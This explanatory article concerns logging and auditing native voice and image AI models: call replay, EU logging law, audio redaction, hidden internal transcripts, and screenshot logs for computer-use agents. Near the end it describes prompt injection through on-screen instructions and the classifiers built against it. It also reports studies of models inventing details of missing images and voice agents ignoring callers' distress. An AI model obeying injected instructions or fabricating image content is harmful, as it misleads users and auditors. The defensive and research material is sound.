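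Another approach is to supply the earlier conversation as text and play only the disputed turn. This avoids the problem with the order of questions, but it leaves out the earlier audio, any unfinished background work and the model's hidden state. If the model misread the number partly because of something in the caller's voice a minute earlier, this test would not reproduce the cause.

A single replay means little, because voice models do not give the same result every time. When Parloa repeated parts of its tests with the same recordings and settings, about 20% of the items changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, while the overall scores stayed about the same. If a model were right 90% of the time in both runs, 20% of the items could change only if every item it got wrong in the first run was right in the second, and an equal number of new ones were wrong.

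Rare errors therefore need many replays. If an agent misreads a certain number in 1 run out of 20, the chance that 20 independent replays all go well is:

0.95^20 ≈ 36%

An insurer would need to replay the call 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once, so it learns very little about an error this rare from five replays without an error.

With enough runs, an investigator can use replay as an experiment by removing the background noise from the caller's turn, having someone read the same words in a calmer voice, or changing one line of the agent's instructions. If the agent gets the number wrong in 30 of 100 runs with a television in the background and in 2 of 100 without it, the noise clearly makes the error more likely, which would be a good reason to improve the system. These results do not prove that the noise caused the error in the original call, since the agent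 sometimes fails without it.

Asking a fork why the agent repeated the wrong number may not reveal the cause. The model would probably give a plausible answer, such as that the line was unclear, but that answer would be new text generated after the event, and the model may have no access to whatever caused the original mistake.

Long calls are even harder to reconstruct. A recording may show that the caller mentioned an injured passenger near the start, but GPT-Live may later have been working from a summary that left the passenger out, and the recording doesn't include that summary. By default, the Realtime API drops the oldest messages when the context is full.

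For these reasons, the most useful log would combine several types of evidence. Here is an invented example for the policy-number call:

```
10:02:11  caller's turn 3 ends       -> audio file, position 01:14
10:02:12  agent starts its reply     -> model version, instructions version
10:02:13  transcript of turn 3       -> recogniser, version, text
10:02:19  caller interrupts          -> 6.8 seconds of the reply played
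10:06:40  request to create a claim  -> policy number EG007-PX75
10:06:41  claims system responds     -> "no such policy"
```

The last two lines would tell the investigator which number the system used, even if nobody could establish why.

### What the law requires

European law has different rules for logging what an AI system does and for recording what people say on the phone.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the rule, *Article 12*, this requirement will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026 because technical standards and national oversight bodies were not ready,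 according to the recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12* page, the logs must cover events relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, supporting the provider's monitoring after sale, and supporting monitoring by the organisation that uses the system. The appliedAI Institute points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, for which the article lists the minimum that logs must contain, including the input that led to a match.

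An ordinary car-insurance claims line is probably not high-risk under the Act. Annex III covers pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, and systems that sort emergency calls. It also covers emotion recognition, so a claims agent designed to detect distress in callers' voices might count as high-risk.

A high-risk voice agent's log could satisfy the wording of Article 12 without audio, provided that it recorded the relevant events. But if the only record of an emergency call is a parallel transcript that gives the wrong symptom, the operator may not be able to trace the system's mistake. Keeping the audio, at least for calls that went wrong, is a practical way to meet the rule's purpose.

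MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, is much more explicit about audio recording. Investment firms must record phone conversations about client orders, including those intended to lead to a transaction, even if none follows. Written minutes are enough for face-to-face meetings, but a firm can't replace a phone recording with a transcript, however accurate.

| | EU AI Act, Article 12 | MiFID II, Article 16 |
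|---|---|---|
| Covers | High-risk AI systems | Investment firms' calls about client orders |
| Requires events | Yes | Records of the firm's services and transactions |
| Requires audio | Not as a general rule | Yes |
| Requires a transcript | No | No |
| Minimum retention | Six months | Five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks |
| Applies from | December 2027 or August 2028 | January 2018 |

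The AI Act sets the retention period for logs in separate articles. OpenAI stores recordings for 30 days, which is too short for either law, so a company would have to download and archive them itself.

The MiFID II rule also predates today's voice agents, but its duty to keep recordings of client orders does not depend on who takes the order. Part of the rule refers to phones and other equipment that employees and contractors use, so there is some room to argue that it doesn't cover calls that only an AI answers. Even so, a firm that treated such calls as exempt would be taking a considerable risk.

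Neither law requires a firm to record the model's internal state or explain its reply, so a firm could comply with both and still be unable to establish why its agent repeated a wrong number.

### Searching and redacting voices

Text remains the easiest record to search. To search a large audio archive, a company usually transcribes it first, so transcription errors affect the search results. Keeping the audio allows a better recogniser to process the archive again years later. A 2028 recogniser might correct "otoo accident" in a 2026 transcript, and new classifiers could look for sounds, such as crying, that nobody searched for at the time.

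Many companies keep both the transcript and the recording. A reviewer can search the transcript for a phrase and then listen to that part of the call. LiveKit's monitoring service stores transcripts and audio for 30 days. The insurer Lemonade built its own dashboard for replaying customer conversations, according to AI Engineer's summary of a talk on building voice agents.

Removing private information from audio takes more work than removing it from text. If a caller reads out a card number, a program can replace the digits in the transcript with a label. For the recording, the program has to find out when the caller said them and silence that stretch:

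```
recording -> transcript with times -> find card number
          -> start and end of number -> silence that part of the recording
```

This depends on the recogniser. If it fails to recognise the digits as a number, the program leaves them in the recording. If its timings are slightly wrong, the first or last digit may remain. GPT-Live's transcript gives only approximate times for each fragment, so a careful program would silence a little extra on both sides, which might remove a neighbouring word that matters. The program also has to check the agent's channel, because a good agent reads the number back.

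Redacting a card number from the recording after the call does not remove it from the conversation history the model uses during the call. With the Realtime API, a developer can delete a message from that history mid-call. GPT-Live's history is append-only, according to LiveKit's documentation, so a developer cannot change or delete anything in it, and the model might repeat the number later in the call. One way to avoid this is to ask the caller to type the number instead of saying it. On phone calls, the Realtime API can report keypad presses as separate events.

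MiFID II complicates redaction further because its detailed rules require firms to store recordings so that no one can alter or delete the original. A firm can make a redacted copy for training or quality checks, but it still has to protect the full recording.

Even a carefully redacted recording can identify the caller by voice. Software can disguise the voice, but an investigator might then be unable to judge whether the caller sounded confused, or whether the agent had started to imitate the caller's voice, as GPT-4o sometimes did. Someone who steals an archive of recordings could also use it to clone the callers' voices, which they couldn't do with transcripts.

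Some products avoid this risk by keeping only the text. ChatGPT's record mode, which transcribes meetings and voice notes, deletes the audio immediately after transcription, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise compliance information for ChatGPT record mode*. This protects the speakers' voices, but nobody can later use the audio to correct transcription errors, such as "My wife isn't well" where the speaker said "wifi".

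A company that keeps the audio may also lose some control over when to delete it. OpenAI offers developers no public way to delete a stored GPT-Live session before it expires at 30 days. Courts can also extend retention. In 2025, during a copyright lawsuit by *The New York Times*, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve data it would normally have deleted, including ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI told API customers with zero data retention that the order did not affect them because it had never stored their data.

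## Does a native speech model still transcribe internally? An experiment from 2026

If native models turned speech into words internally before answering, a parallel transcript would be a much better substitute for a pipeline's text. Moshi and Qwen-Omni write out their own replies by design, but neither writes down what the user said. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, the independent researcher Jayadev Billa looked for a hidden transcript of the user's words by comparing the answers of speech models with those of pipelines, then examining the vectors inside two of the models. One model behaved almost exactly like a pipeline on some tasks, but the text inside it was a poor record of what the speaker had said.

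### What a recording adds to its words

Billa starts from the information about a task that a recording carries beyond its transcript, which the paper calls the acoustic surplus. For a recording A, its transcript T and the correct answer Y to a question about it:

acoustic surplus = I(A;Y) − I(T;Y)

I(A;Y), the mutual information between the recording and the answer, is the number of bits by which the recording reduces uncertainty about the answer. I(T;Y) is the same quantity for the transcript. The surplus can't be negative, because the recogniser makes the transcript from the recording and can't add information about the answer.

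Suppose a newsreader reads out a story on one of four equally common topics. Identifying the topic takes 2 bits of information. If the words make the topic clear, the recording and the transcript both provide 2 bits, so the surplus is zero. Now suppose that many callers say "I'm fine", half of them calmly and half in tears, and we want to know whether a caller is distressed. The transcript is always the same, so it provides 0 bits. The recording settles the question and provides 1 bit, so the surplus is 1 bit.

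The surplus depends on the question as well as the recording. If a crying caller asks for an appointment on Thursday, the surplus is large for a question about the caller's distress and close to zero for a question about which day they want.

Billa hypothesizes that where the surplus is close to zero, a speech model and a pipeline with the same language model will give the same answers, including the same wrong ones. This is plausible but not guaranteed, since two systems can have the same information and use it differently.

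### Comparing answers and mistakes

Billa tested four speech models that take in sound and answer in text: Ultravox, Qwen2-Audio, Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The five pipelines all used Whisper as the recogniser. Three were "matched", each pairing Whisper with the language model inside one of the three open speech models. Any difference between a speech model's answers and those of its matched pipeline should then come from how the two handle sound. The other two pipelines used another language model, Qwen2.5-7B, one with a large version of Whisper and one with a small version.

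The surplus is close to zero for four of the six tasks: trivia, news topics, commonsense questions and judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. Synthetic voices read the text for these tasks aloud. The other two tasks, identifying the emotion in lines from *Friends* and judging whether a speaker is being sarcastic, depend more on the voice and use real television clips.

To compare two systems answer by answer, Billa used Cohen's kappa, which corrects their rate of agreement for chance:

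kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means the systems always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance. If two systems sort stories evenly into four topics, they will agree on 25% by chance. If they actually agree on 95%, kappa is (0.95 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.93.

Ultravox got exactly this score on news topics when Billa compared it with its matched pipeline. Two pipelines with different versions of Whisper agreed with each other at 0.93 to 0.98 on the tasks where words suffice, so Ultravox was about as close to its pipeline as two pipelines are to each other. On other tasks the agreement was weaker:

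| Kappa with matched pipeline | Ultravox | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Commonsense questions | 0.78 | 0.54–0.85 |
| Positive or negative | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Emotion | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Sarcasm | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The mistakes are even better evidence that Ultravox works like a pipeline. When it and its matched pipeline both got a news topic wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In 81% of these shared mistakes, the words had been transcribed correctly, so the error came from the language model. For example, both classified a story about iTunes selling a Band Aid song as business instead of science and technology. On a commonsense question, both misheard "a mountie" as "Amante", lost the clue that pointed to Canada, and answered New York instead of Toronto.

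Qwen2-Audio diverged much more from its pipeline, but the two may have used different language models. Billa's pipeline used Qwen2-7B, whereas *Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) lists an older model, Qwen-7B, inside Qwen2-Audio. If this is correct, the mismatch could account for some of the divergence. For Ultravox, matching the language models raised kappa on commonsense questions considerably, from 0.65 to 0.78.

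The speech models' lower agreement on emotion and sarcasm probably doesn't mean they were using the voice, because most of them were not very accurate on these tasks. The stronger Qwen2.5 pipeline identified 52% of the emotions from the words alone, while the three open speech models identified 30 to 44% with the recording. Qwen2-Audio answered 53% of the sarcasm questions correctly, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Gemini was the exception, with 68% on sarcasm against the pipeline's 60%.

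Billa also mixed in a babble of other voices as loud as the speaker. The stronger pipeline lost 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points of accuracy on the tasks that can be solved from the words alone. The speech models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on the sentiment and commonsense tasks. On sentiment, Gemini went from 2 points ahead of the pipeline to nearly 6 points behind.

A parallel transcript can therefore be correct even when the native model misrecognized the caller's words. High agreement on clean recordings doesn't guarantee that the two will agree on a call from a busy kitchen.

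### Looking for words inside the model

A language model passes its vectors through a series of layers, 32 in Ultravox's case. After the last layer, it uses a large table of numbers to turn a vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine the next word. A technique called the logit lens applies the same table to vectors from earlier layers. Billa used it on the positions where Ultravox was processing sound:

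1. Play the model 1,000 spoken sentences and save its vectors at nine layers.
2. Turn each vector into scores for all the tokens in the vocabulary.
3. Keep the token with the highest score.
4. Count how many of the resulting tokens appear anywhere in the correct transcript.

Almost none matched in the first half of the model. The share rose to 8% at layer 20, 15% at layer 24 and 34% at layer 31, the last layer. Some of the output was recognisable. For example, the lens produced "the House of Commons in July" where the speaker's sentence contained "House of Commons on April 27th 1992".

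The 34% is a share of the decoded tokens, so it does not mean that Billa recovered a third of the speaker's words. The count also ignores word order and gives "the" as much weight as a name. Still, Ultravox forms something like text from the sound, even though its design does not require a transcript. Qwen2-Audio reached only 23%, mostly in fragments and in several languages.

To test whether the text inside the model affects the answer or is only a by-product, Billa erased it. Billa trained a simple classifier to predict the first word of each sentence from the model's vectors, then removed the directions in the vectors that made this prediction possible. For example, if a vector had only two numbers and the first encoded the word, erasing that direction would turn (3, 5) into (0, 5). The real erasure removed 159 directions at all nine layers. As a control, Billa removed 159 random directions.

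| Ultravox's accuracy | No erasure | Text directions erased | Random directions erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 82.9% | 0.0% | 78.9% |
| Positive or negative | 86.1% | 0.0% | 84.6% |
| Commonsense questions | 70.4% | 0.1% | 58.6% |
| Emotion | 40.8% | 0.0% | 18.9% |

Qwen2-Audio also fell to zero on every task. Billa concludes that both models need their internal text to do the tasks.

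The zeros are suspiciously low, though, because a model that had only lost the speaker's words could still guess "positive" or "negative" and be right about half the time. A score of zero suggests that it could no longer write a usable answer. Billa kept the erasure running while the model wrote its reply, which is also text, so the procedure may have damaged the model's writing as well as its listening. A milder erasure aimed at individual letters left Ultravox with 64% on sentiment and 9% on news topics. The experiment shows that Ultravox depends on these directions, but not how much it uses them to understand the speaker and how much to write the answer.

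In other tests, Billa found that loudness and, to a lesser extent, pitch were still readable in the last layer. Removing them lowered Ultravox's scores by only 3 points on emotion and 4 on sarcasm. The model apparently had information about the voice but made little use of it.

### Why the hidden text makes a poor log

Billa then gave the words decoded from layer 31 of Ultravox to a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B, the language model inside Ultravox. Llama answered the same questions, using those words as a transcript. If the words contained the information Ultravox was using, the two models should have given the same answers. The table compares the results with those from giving Llama an ordinary Whisper transcript.

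| Kappa with Ultravox's answers | Text recovered from inside | Whisper transcript |
|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Commonsense questions | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Positive or negative | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| Emotion | 0.15 | 0.56 |

The recovered text kept keywords such as "football" or "stocks", and a few of these are enough to identify a topic. Sentiment often depends on words like "not" or "barely", which the decoding easily loses. Llama judged sentiment correctly from the recovered text only 51% of the time. An auditor with a log like this might learn that a caller talked about a bank transfer, but not whether the caller authorised it.

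On three of the four tasks, the Whisper transcript predicted Ultravox's answers far better than the hidden text did, even though Ultravox never received the transcript. An operator with full access to a model's internals should therefore still keep an ordinary parallel transcript. The hidden text might add something when the model mishears a word that the recogniser gets right. In the insurance call, it could in principle have helped to show whether the agent misheard the policy number or misspoke it. But this method loses details such as exact letters and digits, and OpenAI's customers have no access to the hidden layers. A decoder trained for the job might recover more than the logit lens, which involves no training.

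### Newer models understand the words better

Billa's results may not apply to current voice products. The three open models have only 5.6 to 8.4 billion parameters, and Google has since released several generations of Gemini. All four models answered in text, and Billa examined the internals of only two.

How well speech models understand words has changed. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (Cuervo, Seto et al., 2025) defines the "text–speech understanding gap" as how much worse a speech model does on spoken questions than its original language model does on the same questions in writing. The paper identifies two causes. The model forgets some of what it learned from text, and it responds differently to the same sentence when it is spoken. In the paper's experiments, the second cause better predicted poor results in speech.

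*Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) reports an average modality gap of 21.2 percentage points for Qwen2-Audio, 3.1 for the newer Qwen2.5-Omni, and 4.3 for a pipeline of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2-Audio therefore understood speech much less well than Qwen2.5-Omni, so its divergence from the pipeline may be a weak guide to how newer models behave. A small gap leaves less room for a native model and a pipeline to differ, but it doesn't prove that they give the same individual answers.

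OpenAI's voice models have improved in the same way. Artificial Analysis' *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024) reports that GPT-4o answered 92% of the benchmark's questions correctly in writing and 66% as a native speech model. A pipeline built around GPT-4o came close to the written score. GPT-Realtime-2, which OpenAI released in May 2026, scored 96.6% at its "high" reasoning setting, up from 81.4% for GPT-Realtime-1.5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new voice model brings GPT-5-level reasoning to real-time conversations*. Several models have since passed 99%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*. Scores depend heavily on the amount of reasoning, since the same leaderboard lists GPT-Realtime-2 at only 71.8% on its "minimal" setting.

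The 96.6% score is evidence that the model can reason about spoken words, but it doesn't measure whether the model uses tone. Big Bench Audio consists of 1,000 questions read by synthetic voices, such as how many fruits are in a list or whether a set of directions leads back to the start. A correct transcript contains everything needed to answer them.

GPT-Realtime-2 did much less well on Audio MultiChallenge, with a pass rate of 48.5%, although this was up from its predecessor's 34.7%. According to OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026), this benchmark tests longer conversations, including how a model handles speakers who correct themselves. That makes it closer to the case of the freight caller who changed "eighteen thousand" to "eighteen thousand five hundred", but it still mainly tests whether a model understands what people say.

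### How much newer models use the voice

If a model's decisions depend on tone, a transcript cannot fully explain them. Early evidence suggested that models mostly ignored tone. In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) played models neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in different emotional voices. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 35% of the emotions and Qwen3-Omni 29%, where random guessing would give 12.5%. When Qwen2.5-Omni received the transcript along with the sound, its score fell from 34% to 20%, presumably because the neutral words biased it towards a neutral answer.

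Models differ widely, however. Koduru and colleagues asked models to describe the tone of recordings in which the same sentences were spoken in seven styles. Qwen2.5-Omni was right 54% of the time and Qwen2-Audio 20%, while guessing would score 14%. Qwen2.5-Omni recognised 94% of the whispered clips, and Qwen2-Audio 1%. Koduru and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen2.5-Omni's training to speak as well as listen. This explanation is tentative, because the two models also differ in other ways, including the adapter between the sound encoder and the language model.

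*Beyond the Transcript* (Peng, Nuchged and Yao, 2026) reports the broadest measurements, covering 19 open models and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 92 tasks. It measures something like a practical version of the acoustic surplus, namely how much of the extra information a model turns into correct answers. The researchers had a synthetic voice read out the transcript of each recording, which preserved the words but replaced the speaker's voice. They then subtracted each model's accuracy on the synthetic readings from its accuracy on the original recordings.

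| Benefit of the original recording, in percentage points | Average of 19 open models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the words | About 0 | About 0 |
| Questions about the whole recording, such as emotion or speaker | 9.8 | 27.7 |
| Questions about details, such as which word the speaker stressed | 3.1 | 26.4 |

A second method, which added the recording to a written transcript, gave similar results. The first row supports Billa's view of tasks that need only the words. The other two rows show that the open models Billa examined are a poor guide to Gemini 3.1 Pro, for which the original sound changed more than a quarter of the answers about the voice. Because the questions in these tests are explicitly about the sound, they measure what a model can use when prompted rather than what it uses in ordinary conversation.

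Open models often contain information about pitch or emotion that they fail to use in their answers. In Gemma-4 12B, a simple classifier reading an early layer could tell which of two segments had the higher pitch 98% of the time, while the model itself answered correctly 49% of the time, no better than chance. The classifier had been trained on the task and was given the point where each segment began. But Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, showed in four other models that such information can affect the answer. Strengthening the "angry" direction in a late layer of Qwen2.5-Omni raised the share of angry clips it recognised from 37% to 100%, although tests of this kind also led to some clips being labelled with the target emotion when it was absent.

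A fairly small amount of training can close much of the gap. Peng and colleagues used 219 hours of audio to train small add-ons for two models. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on questions about details such as stress rose from 34% to 78%, slightly above Gemini's 75%, while its accuracy on questions about words barely changed. An operator could therefore install an update that makes a model much more responsive to callers' voices, and tests based on transcripts would not reveal the change.

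### When a model hears distress and ignores it

The most relevant test of commercial systems is in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026). Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou tested GPT-Realtime-2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two versions of Qwen3.5-Omni on calls in which the voice and words pointed to different decisions. In one, the model played an emergency dispatcher returning a dropped call, and the caller insisted through tears that everything was fine. Each of the four systems ended the call in all five of its attempts. In another, a frightened customer authorised a bank transfer of $8,400, and the systems approved it in 19 of 20 attempts.

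Three of the four systems, including GPT-Realtime-2, could usually detect the speaker's distress. When asked directly whether the speaker sounded distressed or frightened, they answered yes much more often for the emotional clip than for a calm one with the same words. Yet GPT-Realtime-2, which scored 96.6% on spoken reasoning, hung up on the crying caller every time. The voices were synthetic and the number of attempts was small, but the systems behaved so consistently that chance is an unlikely explanation.

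Bartelds and colleagues point out that a reviewer with only the transcript would see a normal conversation and miss the failure. The transcript explains the decision quite well, because the systems acted on the words, but it doesn't show why the decision was wrong.

A few words in the developer's instructions can change this. When Bartelds and colleagues told the systems not to approve a transfer on the words alone if the customer sounded pressured, the systems escalated 15 of the 20 frightened calls and still approved 16 of the 20 calm ones. Two customers could therefore say the same thing and get different results, and the transcript of their words would not show why. In three of the escalated calls, the agent mentioned the customer's voice, which left a clue to the reason in the log. The same kind of instruction changed the response to the crying caller in only one attempt.

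Writing down the tone can help the model as well as the reviewer. *Hear2Act* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that recommended flights and other services to simulated users with unstated preferences. A hesitant "That could work..." signalled that the assistant should ask more questions. Two speech models, Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen2-Audio, found the best option 14.3% of the time with only the transcript and 15.1% with the sound as well. The rate rose to 39.6% when the models first wrote down whether the user sounded satisfied and then used that note to decide what to do. It was 40.5% when the note was always correct.

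As with Moshi's text stream, developers therefore have a commercial reason to produce text that they can filter and log. Unlike a parallel transcript, the note is an input to the decision. It can still be wrong about the user. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-Omni judged 85% of the clips correctly, so about one note in seven would mislead both the assistant and anyone reading the log.

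## Image understanding: from written captions to direct vision

A caption pipeline lets a language model that cannot process images answer questions about them. Current models process images directly, so an operator who wants to check or record what a model received has to handle images as well as text.

### What the language model received in Socratic Models

Zeng, Attarian and colleagues (2022), in *Socratic Models*, built caption pipelines at Google by connecting existing models through text. Their vision model could not write. It compared a picture with lists of ready-made phrases, and the program copied the best matches into a prompt for GPT-3:

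| Slot in the prompt | What could fill it |
|---|---|
| Type of image | Photo, cartoon, sketch or painting |
| People | None, one, two, three, several or many |
| Place | The three best matches from a list of places |
| Objects | The best matches from a list of objects |

GPT-3 then wrote 20 possible captions, and the vision model picked the one that best matched the picture. Photographs of four and five people could both become "several people", leaving GPT-3 no way to tell them apart. The system also rarely captured the colour of a shirt, a facial expression or where objects were relative to each other.

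The same method turned first-person video into a written event log by captioning key moments. The language model then answered questions from the log. Asked when the wearer had last had coffee, it answered 10:17 AM. Anyone could check that answer by finding the entry in the log. Zeng and colleagues listed this "interpretable window" into the system's behaviour as one of the method's benefits.

A filter on the prompt could check everything GPT-3 received from the picture, as a transcript filter can in a speech pipeline, but it could not detect anything the vision model had missed.

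### A photographed prescription

A caption can omit details needed to answer a question about an image. In a hypothetical example, a user photographs a handwritten prescription for warfarin, a blood thinner, on a kitchen table and asks how much to take. The dose is 2.5 mg once a day, but the decimal point is faint, and the patient's name is in the corner. A captioning model might write "a handwritten prescription on a wooden table", which leaves out the drug, the dose and the name.

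| Missing from the caption | Privacy | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and dose | Hides what the patient is being treated for | The language model can't answer, or guesses a typical dose |
| Handwriting | Hides the doctor's writing and signature | Nothing shows that the dose is hard to read |
| Name in the corner | Hides who the patient is | The user may be holding someone else's prescription |
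| Date | Little effect | The prescription may be years old |

Leaving out the name is the clearest gain for privacy, because the language model cannot repeat a name it never received and the name stays out of the text log. Leaving out the dose also protects the patient, but the system then cannot answer the question.

A more detailed caption could be more dangerous. If the captioning model misses the faint decimal point in "2.5 mg" and writes "warfarin 25 mg", the language model receives a dose ten times too high, with no sign that the handwriting was ambiguous. A model that takes in the photograph itself receives the decimal point, along with the name, and could ask the user to check the dose with a pharmacist.

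### How GPT-4V replaced the caption checks

OpenAI made image input widely available in September 2023 with GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that takes in images directly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), red teamers found that the model could miss characters, overlook mathematical symbols and merge pieces of text that were close together. Any of these mistakes could make it misread a prescription, and Be My Eyes, an organisation that used GPT-4V to describe photographs to blind people, warned its users not to rely on it for that purpose.

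OpenAI combined checks on text, checks on pictures and training:

| Safeguard | Works on | Result in OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Text moderation | The written prompt and answer | Not reported |
| Text recognition followed by moderation | Writing in the picture | Not reported separately |
| Detection of explicit images | The picture | Not reported |
| Refusal to identify people | The model's behaviour | Refused more than 98% of requests |
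| Refusal of illicit advice | The model's behaviour | Refused 97.2% |
| Refusal of unfounded judgments about people | The model's behaviour | Refused 100% |

The second safeguard most resembles checking a caption. Optical character recognition (OCR) software extracts any writing from the picture, and a moderation classifier scores that text. The text is the visual equivalent of a parallel transcript, but it covers only the writing. For the prescription, OCR might return the medicine and the patient's name, but for a photograph of a wound it would return nothing.

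A picture and a text can be harmless separately but harmful together, and a filter that receives only one of them cannot judge such a request. OpenAI trained GPT-4V on such examples before running the tests that produced the 97.2% figure.

A separate safety model that takes images can also judge a request and picture together, if it receives both. It typically returns a category or a score, which is enough to block a request but gives a human reviewer much less information than a caption would. A reviewer who wants to know why the model flagged a picture usually has to look at it.

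Refusals also replaced some of the privacy that captions had provided by accident. The prompt in *Socratic Models* had no slot for a person's identity, whereas GPT-4V receives the face and has to be trained not to name the person. This gives developers more choice over what the model says about a face. Many blind users told Be My Eyes that they wanted to know what the people around them looked like, and OpenAI was working on a way to describe faces without identifying anyone.

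OpenAI scans images sent to its developer services, including screenshots from models that operate computers, for child sexual abuse material. If a classifier flags an image, OpenAI keeps it for human review, even under zero data retention.

### Models that operate a computer from screenshots

Anthropic's *Computer use tool* lets the company's Claude models operate a desktop. Claude requests a screenshot, the developer's program captures one and sends it back, and Claude replies with actions such as a mouse click or some text to type. The cycle repeats until the task is finished:

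```
screenshot -> Claude -> written action -> [permission check] -> computer
     ^                                                            |
     +------------------------------------------------------------+
```

The input is an image, but the actions are written out as text, so a developer can block them before they run. OpenAI offers a similar tool, and its sample program allows a left click only inside one button. The program checks the button's position again just before clicking, in case the page has moved.

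Checking the input is harder, because a web page or picture on the screen may contain instructions that the model mistakes for the user's. Anthropic runs classifiers on what the tool returns, including screenshots. If they flag a possible instruction of this kind, they steer Claude to check whether it came from the user. This is weaker than removing the instruction, as a filter could do with a caption, because Claude still receives the picture and has to judge correctly whether to follow the instruction. Anthropic tells developers to keep Claude away from sensitive data and actions even with the classifiers.

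For tasks on web pages, both companies also offer tools that read the page itself. OpenAI's can give the model the page's text and a list of its buttons and fields. This restores some intermediate text that a filter can check, though it may omit the content of photographs and charts.

Screenshots are also essential to the log. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude clicks at position (512, 742). Without the screenshot, an investigator cannot tell whether Claude clicked "Cancel" or "Pay now".

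The log has to contain the screenshot that Claude received, which may be less detailed than the user's screen. Anthropic's sample code limits a screenshot to 1.15 million pixels and its longer side to 1,568. For a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, the scale factor is:

√(1,150,000 / (1,920 × 1,080)) ≈ 0.745

Claude then receives a picture of 1,429 by 804 pixels, with 55% as many pixels as the screen. An investigator looking at the full-size version might read a warning in small print that was illegible to Claude. The developer's program has to convert the coordinates of Claude's click back to the screen's scale, so (512, 742) becomes about (688, 996). If the log omits the scale factor, the investigator may look at the wrong button. Claude can also zoom in on part of the screen at full resolution, so the log should include those pictures too.

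Even a complete set of screenshots can miss steps, because Claude can return several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a request for a new screenshot. If the click misses its target, the text may go into the wrong field, and the next screenshot shows only the result. Anthropic therefore advises developers who need a person's approval for important actions to request it before each action rather than once per batch.

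Screenshots also take up a lot of context in long tasks. Each one uses roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, so a hundred use 100,000 to 180,000. Some developers delete older screenshots from the conversation to save space. Anthropic advises against this on its newest models because it invalidates the reasoning that came after the deleted screenshot. Developers who do it anyway should keep the screenshots in the log and record when each one left the model's context.

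Anthropic leaves the storage of screenshots to the developer. Screenshots can contain much more private information than the task requires, such as a message that appears in the corner while Claude is filling in a form.

### Why a model's description is a report

A developer can recover something like a caption by asking the model to describe the image. Anthropic recommends telling Claude to state in one sentence what each screenshot shows and whether the last step worked. This stops Claude from assuming its actions have succeeded and produces text that people can search.

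In a caption pipeline, the caption is the language model's input, whereas a native model's description is part of its output and can be produced without using the picture. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Mirage* by removing the pictures from a set of visual questions in 20 categories and sending only the questions to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing pictures more than 60% of the time. With the kind of additional instructions that researchers often use in evaluations, most models did so 90 to 100% of the time.

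The invented details included car number plates, expiry dates and medical diagnoses. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between these descriptions and the models' descriptions of real pictures. So if the photograph of the prescription failed to upload, a model might still report a medicine and a dose, and a text-only log would look normal.

Correct answers don't prove that a model used the picture either. On six established benchmarks, four models kept on average 70 to 80% of their accuracy when researchers removed the pictures. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. On the test questions, it outscored every leading multimodal model and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

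Newer models have replaced the ones in these tests and may be better at detecting a missing picture. The experiments also do not show that models ignore pictures they do receive. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that the output alone cannot show whether a model used a picture, so it compares the model's answers with and without the picture. An investigator could do the same with the prescription. If the model reports "2.5 mg" with the photograph and a different dose each time without it, the photograph probably determined the answer. If it reports "once a day" in both cases, the test reveals little, because that instruction is common enough for the model to produce without the photograph.

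Another method is to compare the description with the picture. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) uses a second model as a judge. The judge separates sentences that describe the picture from those that draw conclusions, then marks each description as faithful or unfaithful. This can catch a wrong dose if the judge reads the picture correctly. But even an accurate description may have had no influence on the answer.

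### Models that reason with pictures

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, which could crop, enlarge and rotate a picture while working on an answer. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) reports that this approach scored 95.7% on V*, a test of finding small details in large pictures. OpenAI has since retired both models from ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Thinking with images* includes an example in which o3 is asked to read a notebook. The displayed reasoning mixes written notes with steps labelled "Analyzed image". In the notes, o3 says that the writing is upside down, so it will rotate the picture and then crop the lower part. It then reads the writing in the processed picture, so someone with only the notes cannot check whether the crop cut off a line.

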